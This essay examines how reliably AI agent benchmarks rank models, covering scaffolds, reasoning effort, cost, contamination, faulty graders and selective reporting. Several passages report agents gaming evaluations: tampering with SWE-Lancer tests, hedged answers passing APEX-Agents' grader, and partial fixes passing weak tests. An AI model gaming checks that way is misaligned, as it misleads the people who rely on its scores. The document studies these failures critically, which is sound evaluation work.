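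Models also have strengths that help on some benchmarks but not on others. A model may be unusually good at working with web pages, or a scaffold may suit it only for programming. In a ranking of general agent ability, these differences are noise too, and they partly cancel out when the ranking combines several benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that a ranking of models across different kinds of work has a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the reliability to 0.75 without requiring more attempts.

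These two figures also imply how reliability would rise with the number of benchmarks. At a reliability of 0.44, the noise is 1.27 times as large as the signal, and at 0.75 it is a third as large. In Hardy and colleagues' formula, one part of the noise is divided by the number of benchmarks, and the rest stays constant as long as the total number of tasks and scaffolds does. To fit both figures, the first part must make up about 83% of the noise on a single benchmark. Three benchmarks would then give a reliability of about 0.64, and adding more could not raise it above about 0.82 without more tasks or scaffolds.

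Pooling can also save money. Running everything in HAL costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71.

Hardy and colleagues checked their pooled estimates of the models' strength against rankings on four benchmarks they had left out. The estimates put about 89% of the pairs of models in the same order as those rankings, compared with about 73% for a plain average of HAL scores. That is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involve only six or seven models.

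### A study that finds stable rankings

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that agents' rankings stayed stable when the scaffolds changed, even though predictions of their scores became much worse.

Ndzomga studied whether a benchmark's operator could save money by running only some of the tasks. The method keeps the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to show which agent is better. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks.

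To test scaffolds, Ndzomga set aside all the agents that used one scaffold, chose tasks based on the other agents' results, and then predicted the full results of the agents set aside. The predicted scores were often wrong. The best method explained 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% when Ndzomga set aside one agent at a time. The predicted rankings were more accurate, and the best method still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

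The two studies share some of their data. On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of the model ranking at 0.148, while Ndzomga's reduced ranking has a correlation of 0.909 with the full ranking.

Both numbers can be right, because Ndzomga ranks complete agents. An agent in this study keeps its scaffold throughout, and only the tasks change. Suppose two models score as follows in two scaffolds:

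| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 50% | 55% |

If half the tasks produce the same four scores as the full set, the two rankings agree perfectly by Ndzomga's method. In both, model A ranks first in scaffold 1 and last in scaffold 2. But these scores don't show whether A or B is the better model, which is what Hardy and colleagues ask. Ndzomga's finding matches their high figures for complete systems and does not contradict their low figures for models.

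Ndzomga argues that scaffolds affect rankings less than scores, because shifting or stretching all the scores together doesn't change their order. This is true only if a scaffold affects every model in the same way, and the reversals that Liu and colleagues found show that it sometimes doesn't.

Ndzomga's correlations may also be higher than they would be on fresh tasks. The full ranking includes the tasks in the reduced one, so the two partly agree by construction. Even 90% agreement leaves one pair in ten in the wrong order. Those are probably mostly pairs with close scores, such as the ones at the top of a leaderboard.

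New releases are a particular problem for the method because a much stronger model may solve nearly all the tasks that used to be of medium difficulty, and those tasks then no longer separate it from competing models. Ndzomga therefore recommends rerunning the full benchmark after a large jump in ability.

A study could settle what remains unclear by running the same models in, say, six scaffolds on the same tasks. It could then check how well the ranking of systems on half the tasks matches their ranking on the other half, and how well the ranking of models in three of the scaffolds matches their ranking in the other three.

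### Reasoning effort and tokens

The same model in the same scaffold can still get very different scores, depending on how much it reasons. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings in both setups:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
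| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the standard setup, but scores in the adapted setup vary by only about three points across all effort settings. With reasoning off, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapted setup than it did at maximum effort in the standard one. An analyst who tested only one setup would have misjudged how much reasoning effort matters in the other.

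More reasoning also made the test cheaper in most cases, probably because the agent wasted fewer moves, and each move requires sending the long record again. ARC Prize deducts points for extra moves but not for extra reasoning.

The odd result at low effort may be partly due to chance. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so a difference of a few points between two settings means little.

The effort setting used in testing can affect a new leader's score. Opus 5 took first place in July with 30.2%, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was only time to test it at high effort. GPT-6 Astra scored eight points higher at maximum effort than at high effort on the same setup, so Opus 5's official score may understate what it could do.

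Effort also helps explain Sonnet 4.6's narrow lead over Opus 4.6 on GDPval-AA in February. Sonnet used 280 million tokens, or about 1.3 million for each of the 220 tasks, while Opus used 160 million, or about 0.7 million per task.

Sonnet 4.6 also used nearly five times as many tokens as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, which used 58 million. Artificial Analysis expected Sonnet 4.6's work to beat Sonnet 4.5's in more than 85% of comparisons. Some of that improvement may come from working longer on each task and some from better judgement. To separate the two, a tester would have to give both models the same number of tokens.

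A fixed token limit has its own problems, though, because models from different companies may split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a model trained to work at length may do badly when cut short. A spending limit is easier to compare across companies.

### Rankings at equal cost

To rank models at equal cost, a tester runs each one at several settings and records the score and cost of each run. The best model for a given budget is the one that scores highest without exceeding it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots results this way, with a line joining each model's reasoning settings.

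A setting is worth considering only if no other is both cheaper and at least as good. The settings that pass this test form the "cost frontier". These are the costs and scores of three OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-3, each at its best setting:

| Model | Adapted setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.2% for $1,500 | 54.9% for $5,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% for $4,100 | 70.3% for $24,200 |
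| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% for $18,817 | 62.7% for $26,098 |

In the adapted setup, a buyer with $2,000 would choose Sol, while $5,000 would be enough for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra is not on the frontier in either setup, because GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher and costs less.

A cost limit can reverse the order. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, and according to a note on its leaderboard, the leaderboard shows only systems below that amount. Under this rule, Sol would rank first of the three on the standard setup, because both versions of Astra cost too much. ARC Prize evidently makes exceptions, since it published all 12 of GPT-6 Astra's results and each of those runs cost more than $17,000.

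Companies can also choose settings that favor their own model. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that the model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran Astra at its extra-high setting but compared it with Fable at its most expensive setting, maximum. A fairer comparison would include Fable's cheaper settings, which might have scored nearly as well.

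The two scores also covered different tasks. Astra's included all 122, while Fable's left out nine in which a substitute model had replaced it. Full marks on those nine would have raised Fable's average by at most 7.4 points, and by less the higher its score on the other 113. That would have erased Astra's lead only if Fable had scored about 25% or lower on those 113.

Fable 5.2's lead on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index also depends on using its most expensive setting. Mowshowitz notes that it ranks first at maximum effort, but at extra-high effort it ties with its closest rivals at 62 points.

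Costs vary far more than scores do. In the HAL data, Ndzomga found that one coding task cost 8 cents with DeepSeek R1 and $32 with Claude Opus 4.1, the lowest and highest costs, which differ by a factor of 400. Several attempts with a cheaper agent can therefore sometimes cost the same as one attempt with a more expensive agent. Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks at $3 per attempt and agent B solves 45% at $1. Three attempts with B also cost $3, and if they are independent, at least one succeeds on 83% of tasks. B is then the better choice if tests can identify the successful attempt, although its real advantage would be smaller because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

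A ranking by cost also depends on prices, which the sellers set. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, the cost of running Astra on ARC-AGI-3 fell from $17,332 for GPT-6 to about $4,100 for GPT-6.2. OpenAI had cut Astra's standard token prices by 20%, which alone would have reduced the cost to about $13,900. Most of the saving therefore probably came from the new model using fewer tokens. But the price cut would have moved Astra up a ranking by cost even if the model hadn't changed.

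## Can a model rise in the rankings without a matching gain in ability?

A model can move up a leaderboard because its training data included the tasks, its developer trained it for the benchmark's format, the grader accepts work it shouldn't, or its developer published only the best of many results. There is good evidence that these things raise scores, but weaker evidence that they change which model ranks first, because most of them help competing models too.

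Suppose model A can solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks unaided and model B can solve 66%. If both have memorized solutions to 15% of the tasks they would otherwise fail, they score 74.5% and 71.1%, and A stays ahead. If only B has memorized solutions, B leads 71.1% to 70%.

### Tasks that models have seen before

The human-written fixes for SWE-bench's tasks are public, and AI labs train models on the same software projects, so a model may have been trained on the solution to a task it is tested on.

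Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested for this in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* by giving ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, without any code, and asking which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On issues from seven projects outside SWE-bench, the best accuracy given in the abstract is 53%, although the paper's chart shows values up to 56%. The gap remained when Liang and colleagues excluded issues that mention the file.

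The seven outside projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are so widely used that they are probably in the training data too. The comparison therefore suggests that models have learned SWE-bench's projects better than other famous ones, but it doesn't show how they perform on unseen code. Accuracy was also lower on newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects, which suggests some memorization of the particular tasks.

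In a second test, the models received the first part of a file and had to continue it from the point where the human repair began. o3-mini reproduced at least one repaired passage exactly in 11.7% of tasks, the lowest share, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%, the highest. If exposure differs that much between models, it could affect their ranking. But Liang and colleagues ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so the results don't rule out that some matches may be short, predictable passages that a stronger model is better at guessing.

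Liu and colleagues used another test for memorization and did not find it. Old tasks have been online longest, so models that rely on memory should do best on them. Across the 500 tasks, the correlation between the year of a repair and the share of the top ten agents that solved it was −0.069, with an interval from −0.148 to 0.012. A negative correlation is consistent with memorization, but this one is close to zero.

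This check can't settle the question. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, so even its newest tasks were public long before the leading agents of 2025 came out. If the models had seen all the tasks, a task's age would make no difference. Liu and colleagues call age only a proxy.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment. They disguised the tasks without changing how the software behaves. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions throughout the project, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the bug. A class called `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.

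| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks only) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

GPT-5.4 mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 to 0.6 points behind. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but unequal familiarity would change a ranking in this way.

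Most of the drop in scores came from the new names. New names alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered one of those models' scores by two points and left the other two unchanged. On one task from the web framework Django, an agent took 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, though it submitted the same repair both times.

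Unfamiliar names might make a task harder for anyone. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4 mini's release, and the model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. Some of the lost familiarity is also useful knowledge, since both programmers and models work faster on Django when they know it well.

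OpenAI found clearer signs that models have memorized particular repairs. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

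Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, and only 8.8 points separate first place from thirtieth on the public leaderboard. A better programmer who had never seen the release notes would probably fail that task.

Public tasks don't always lead to obvious memorization. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, also takes its tasks from public issues. It compared 204 successful repairs with the official ones and found that 44 shared no lines with them, while most of the others overlapped only in part. *DDBench* found no strong evidence of memorization, though a model could remember the idea behind a repair and write it differently.

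The simplest remedy is to use newer tasks. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. But if new tasks are public, later models may train on them too.

### Training for a familiar format

A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's without using the benchmark itself. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, may be an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the previous record was 7.8%, held by GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Anthropic's Fable models scored around 20%.

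ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. The model solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. It also translated puzzles into algebra and worked out its own equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do.

Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic could have had people label good moves, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles, then rewarded the model in training for exploring and correcting itself. Anthropic has not explained the model's gain on the benchmark, and there is no evidence that it trained the model on the actual games.

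On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, but says Witness can't identify what data Anthropic used.

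Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller.

Under both explanations Opus 5 improved, but they differ on how far the improvement extends beyond games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The two benchmarks use different scales, so the sizes of the gains are hard to compare, and the order of the models is more informative. Opus 5 was about ten points ahead of the Fable models on ARC-AGI-3, whose format was well known, but level with Fable 5 on Witness, which is private. This favours Ning's explanation somewhat, though Witness may be too small to separate the two models. Running both models on a large set of new games, half with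 common mechanics and half with strange ones, would be a much better test.

Training for a benchmark's format teaches a model some skill, so the score misleads only if readers take it as a measure of general reasoning. Ning expects the skill to broaden as developers train on more unusual cases, and compares this to coding, where models first mastered short exercises such as HumanEval and later became useful agents.

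Keeping the games secret doesn't solve this problem, because the private games follow the same format as the 25 public ones. A better safeguard is to compare the result with a benchmark that developers have had less reason to train for, as Ning did.

### Faulty tasks and graders

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing would score 38% on the airline tasks of tau-bench, a customer service benchmark. An agent using GPT-4o scored 35%. In 38% of the tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged, even if it never replies.

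Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into a checklist with two main questions. Does an agent need the ability the benchmark is supposed to test in order to succeed? And does a passing grade mean that the agent did the task? Of ten well-known benchmarks, seven had problems with the first question and seven with the second.

The errors were sometimes large, and they went in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
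|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid software jobs) | Agents could tamper with the tests | Up to 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests varied too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | Loose matching and an unchecked judge model | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (desktop programs), browser tasks | Websites had changed since the benchmark came out | 28 points too low for one agent |

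Agents sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task. On APEX-Agents, some models gave hedged answers, and Opus 5 took the lead after Mercor removed or withheld those models' scores. This is the clearest case in which a weakness in a grader seems to have decided which model ranked first.

Weak tests also let wrong patches pass on SWE-bench Verified. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. Neighbouring agents on the leaderboard often differ by a single task, so very few wrong verdicts are enough to move an agent by a place.

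Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed.

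*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger search for faults. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 read the instructions, environment and grading code of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault, meaning one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks and 14.1% for coding benchmarks.

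Some of these reports are wrong. When people checked 56 of the reported major faults, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The auditor also missed 7 of the 21 problems that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently decided to fix. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than a quarter, but it is clearly not close to zero.

Wang and colleagues then recalculated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard without the faulty tasks, using an audit that had also read records of agents' runs. The first three agents kept their places. Further down, the result depended on whether they removed only tasks with major faults or those with minor ones as well:

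| Agent | Original place | Without major faults | Without major or minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| mini-SWE-agent with MiniMax M2.5 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Warp | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15 | 14 | 7 |

Warp drops four places under one rule and rises seven under the other. MiniMax M2.5 and Opus 4.6, which use the same scaffold, swap places under the first rule but not under the second. These moves look large because the agents' scores are so close. Under the broader rule, only 0.8 points separate fourth place from fifteenth, so most of the reshuffling could be chance.

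Terminal-Bench 2 also kept its leader, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, but the places below it changed more. ForgeCode, an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from fifth to twelfth once all the flagged tasks were removed. Its score rose by 7.5 points, whereas many competitors gained more than ten, so it must have done relatively well on the flagged tasks. It may have guessed what the tasks' authors wanted, or the auditor may have flagged tasks that were fine.

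Removing flawed tasks creates a new risk of selective reporting, because a developer could remove only the ones its own model fails. Because of this risk, Wang and colleagues published their evidence for each fault instead of an official corrected ranking. An operator can reduce the risk by setting the exclusion rule before seeing how it affects the scores.

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. People still need to confirm what such an audit finds, but a benchmark builder can now afford to run one before every release.

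### Lucky passes

An agent can also pass a test after working badly. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It compared each run with other successful runs on the same task and classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent repeated failed attempts, skipped checking its work, or jumped back and forth between exploring and editing.

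When they ranked the models by the quality of their successful runs instead of by pass rate, some moved by as many as five places. That doesn't mean that luck had put them in the wrong place. If a lucky pass simply counts as a failure, the order hardly changes:

| Model | Pass rate | Share of passes that were lucky | Pass rate without lucky passes | Place by quality of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
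| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% | 87.5% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% | 62.8% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% | 52.1% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% | 46.0% | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% | 38.9% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% | 39.6% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% | 33.5% | 3 |

Only GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places, and less than a point separates them. GPT-4o's rise from eighth to third reflects how tidily it works when it succeeds, and is weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

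Most lucky passes end in a correct repair. In about a third of lucky passes, or 3.6% of all successful runs, the agent fixed only part of the problem and passed because the tests were too weak. Only these are clearly false successes. An agent that fixes a bug by trial and error has still fixed it, though the agent may cost more and be riskier to use where it can't undo its mistakes.

### Choosing which results to publish

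A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best result benefits from luck even if the versions are equally good. The best-known case is from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. With 27 equally good variants, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors too high. If the standard error is five points, the gain is about ten points, which equals the spread among the four models that shared first place in the text ranking in October 2025.

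Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 to Arena that was tuned to please voters, and it ranked second. The version the public could download ranked far lower when Arena tested it. Arena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Arena rejected *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s charge of unfairness. It invited every developer to submit more models and argued that one company's decision to run more tests is not unfair to the others. That is a fair point about access, but running more tests still gives a company a statistical advantage. Fresh votes on the released model remove this advantage because they are unlikely to favor the model by chance again, though they don't correct for a model having learned what voters like. Singh and colleagues also objected that a few large companies' models appeared in far more comparisons than other models. Arena's July 2025 reweighting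 reduces the effect of that imbalance on the ratings.

Agent benchmarks give developers more choices, including the scaffold, the reasoning effort and the competitor's settings. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's score from the adapted setup, which raised the reported result by 37 points. The difference was smaller on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI gave the best score as 80.9%, while the top score in the simple scaffold that the benchmark's operators use for every model was 76.8%.

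A laboratory can also stop reporting a benchmark. OpenAI published detailed reasons when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, but a laboratory can leave a benchmark out of a launch table because its new model did badly on it. Readers can find missing benchmarks by comparing the table with the one from the previous launch.

Tests by independent operators avoid some of these problems, but before a launch the developer decides which version they can test and for how long. The public version may also change, as Fable 5 did between Mercor's two tests. Operators could catch such changes by running a second test on the version customers can buy. They could also state how many unreleased versions they tested for each company.

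### What private tasks can and can't prevent

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of held-out tests in its Intelligence Index to 40% to make the index harder to game. Held-out tests use tasks that the operator keeps private. AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, its tests of business projects and factual knowledge, each accounted for 15 percentage points. The physics test CritPt accounted for the other 10, though only its solutions are private. Later that month, AutomationBench-AA replaced a public test worth 5%, which would bring the held-out total to 45%.

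Private tasks protect well against the kind of exposure that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, because a model can't memorize a solution that was never online and a developer can't tune a scaffold to tasks it has never seen. The protection is weaker after the first test. The operator usually has to send the tasks to a model running on the developer's servers, and must then trust the developer not to keep or use them.

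Even when tasks are private, a developer can train for the general format, submit several versions of a model, or choose favourable settings. A developer could also hire experts to solve CritPt's public questions and train on their solutions, though this would be expensive.

Outsiders can no longer check the tasks. Researchers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified and tau-bench by reading the instructions and the graders. Liu and colleagues needed SWE-bench's published results for each agent on every task to show that neighbouring agents were too close to separate. If AA-Briefcase had major faults at the 38.4% rate that Wang and colleagues' auditor reported for professional benchmarks, about 35 of its 91 tasks would be affected. The actual rate may well be much lower, but customers have to rely on the operator for that information.

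A benchmark operator can let outsiders check some of its work without making its current tasks public. It could publish the results for each task under a code number, which would be enough for paired tests of whether one model is really ahead. It could also let outside experts inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and publish old tasks when it replaces them.

Another option is to keep public and private sets of similar tasks and report both scores. A model that has memorized the public tasks should do worse on the private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on ARC-AGI-3's public games than in its official result, but this could mean that the public games are easier. Comparing the drop across models is more useful. If most models lose five points on the private set and one loses fifteen, that model's public score is probably due partly to exposure to the public tasks.

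## Does the top-ranked agent also lead on other tasks and in real work?

The agent at the top of one benchmark often ranks lower on another, even in the same month. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first on Agents' Last Exam, a new test of professional projects, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' new test of simulated business projects. It is harder to tell how well either ranking predicts results at work, because the best data on finished work compare people who use AI with people who don't, rather than different models.

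### Four benchmarks, five leaders

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked experts in 55 fields for projects they had already completed at work. The agent gets up to five hours on a computer with the professional software installed. In most tasks, a script compares the agent's files with the expert's. In AA-Briefcase, the agent gets hundreds of emails, chat messages and documents, and has to produce something like a financial model or a board presentation. Artificial Analysis published the first results in *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026).

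Two other rankings date from the autumn. The testing firm Vals AI runs an index of work in areas such as finance and software, and its page *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* shows the best model from each company. SemiAnalysis, which researches chips and AI, published GDPx on 2 November. GDPx covers 11 areas, from chip design to law, and allows up to eight hours per task, according to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. The last row of the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*.

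| Benchmark | Date (2026) | First | Other high places | Missing from the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | June | GPT-5.5, 24.0% | Claude Fable 5, 22.0% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2 |
| AA-Briefcase | 18 June | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 | The companies' own scaffolds |
| Vals Index | 6 October | Gemini 4 Argon, 68.9% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 67.0%; GPT-6 Astra, 63.1% | Gemini 4 Carbon, not yet out |
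| GDPx | 2 November | Claude Opus 5.5, 12.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.9%; GPT-6 Astra, 9.6% | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, not yet out |
| AA-Briefcase | Early December | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1811 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1796; Claude Fable 5.2, 1781 | Any OpenAI model in the top 15 |

GPT-6 Astra was tested on AA-Briefcase in September but isn't in the top 15, so it probably rates below 1653, the lowest rating there. GPT-6.2 Astra may be missing only because it doesn't have a score yet.

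The two autumn rankings are more similar than their different leaders suggest. Gemini 4 Carbon came out after Vals AI's ranking, so the change of leader from Argon to Carbon shows only that Google had released a newer model. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have scores on both benchmarks, and Opus is ahead of the other two on each. Fable leads Astra by 2.7 points on the Vals Index but trails it by 1.1 on GDPx.

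A model can also lead almost everywhere at once. In early July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reported that Fable 5 ranked first on all eight of Artificial Analysis' specialised indices, which cover fields such as law, finance and healthcare. Below first place, the order varied considerably by field. The indices come from one operator and probably share tests, so the eight wins are weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. But Fable 5 also ranked first among live users in Arena's agent ranking, scoring 16.6% above the average model, compared with 8.7% for GPT-5.5.

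### Why the rankings differ

Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Sun and colleagues tested agents on 152 tasks, so GPT-5.5's two-point lead over Fable 5 is about three tasks. On AA-Briefcase, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were 15 points apart in December, and their intervals overlapped.

The scaffold also matters a lot, as results for GPT-5.5 and two other models show. GPT-5.5 ranked first on Agents' Last Exam in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and Fable 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenClaw is an independent scaffold, and ALE-Claw is Sun and colleagues' simplified version of it.

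| Model | Its maker's scaffold | Cursor | OpenClaw | ALE-Claw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 20.7% | 21.1% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.2% | 20.4% | 15.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | – | 20.5% | 11.8% |

GPT-5.5 is 10.8 points ahead of Opus 4.7 when each model uses its maker's scaffold, but only 0.3 points ahead when both use Cursor. If Claude Code lowered Fable 5's score as much as it apparently lowered Opus 4.7's, Fable 5 would have led in Cursor, but there is no published score for that combination.

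Sun and colleagues still find that, among well-engineered systems, the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold. The two seemed to matter about equally on SWE-bench Verified, but teams of very different skill submitted those entries, whereas Sun and colleagues gave every scaffold the same tools for using a desktop. The threefold difference is an average with large exceptions, such as GPT-5.4's 13-point range.

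Safety filters can keep a model from ranking first on GDPx. SemiAnalysis reports that they lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Astra ranks first when these three areas are excluded. SemiAnalysis also attributes Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology to looser filters. A biologist has good reason to count a refused request as a failure, but refusals show very little about what the model could do in biology.

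GDPx may also be biased because the fourteen start-ups that wrote its tasks sell training data to AI companies. A company that buys from one of them may have trained its models on similar work. Tamindir reports no evidence that this affected the ranking.

The benchmarks also reward different habits. AA-Briefcase scores how a document looks as well as whether it is right, so an agent can gain by opening its finished slides and checking them. The two best models for presentation, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, viewed their output an average of 21 and 12 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about once in every ten tasks and often submitted files without viewing them. Artificial Analysis thinks the checking helps, which is plausible, but stronger models may also check more.

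Gemini 3.5 Flash is the clearest example of a model whose rank depends on the test. In May it led APEX-Agents, another test of office work, by about 11 points. In June its AA-Briefcase rating was about 720 points below Fable 5's, although it wrote slightly more text per task. Its APEX-Agents lead may have come partly from the grader, which still accepted hedged answers at the time.

The companies' own figures show larger reversals than these. In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, even at medium reasoning effort, had beaten Fable 5 by 11.4 points, apparently on Agents' Last Exam. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Sol at maximum effort was a point behind Fable 5. Business Standard collected results for the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which beat an early version of Anthropic's Mythos by 2.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trailed Mythos by 18.2 points on SWE-bench Pro, although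 both benchmarks test programming. Each company ran its own tests, so some of that difference may come from settings.

A buyer can get a more reliable ranking of models by combining several benchmarks. This helps most when the buyer has many kinds of work for the agent. But a law firm would learn little from the overall ranking on GDPx, because every model scored zero in law.

### From passing a test to finished work

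An agent can score well on one benchmark and poorly on harder tasks of the same kind. GPT-5.5 in Codex passes 82% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, but it passed 23.3% of the 105 Linux tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of about the same size. However, it ranked first both on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard that Wang and colleagues audited and on Agents' Last Exam as a whole.

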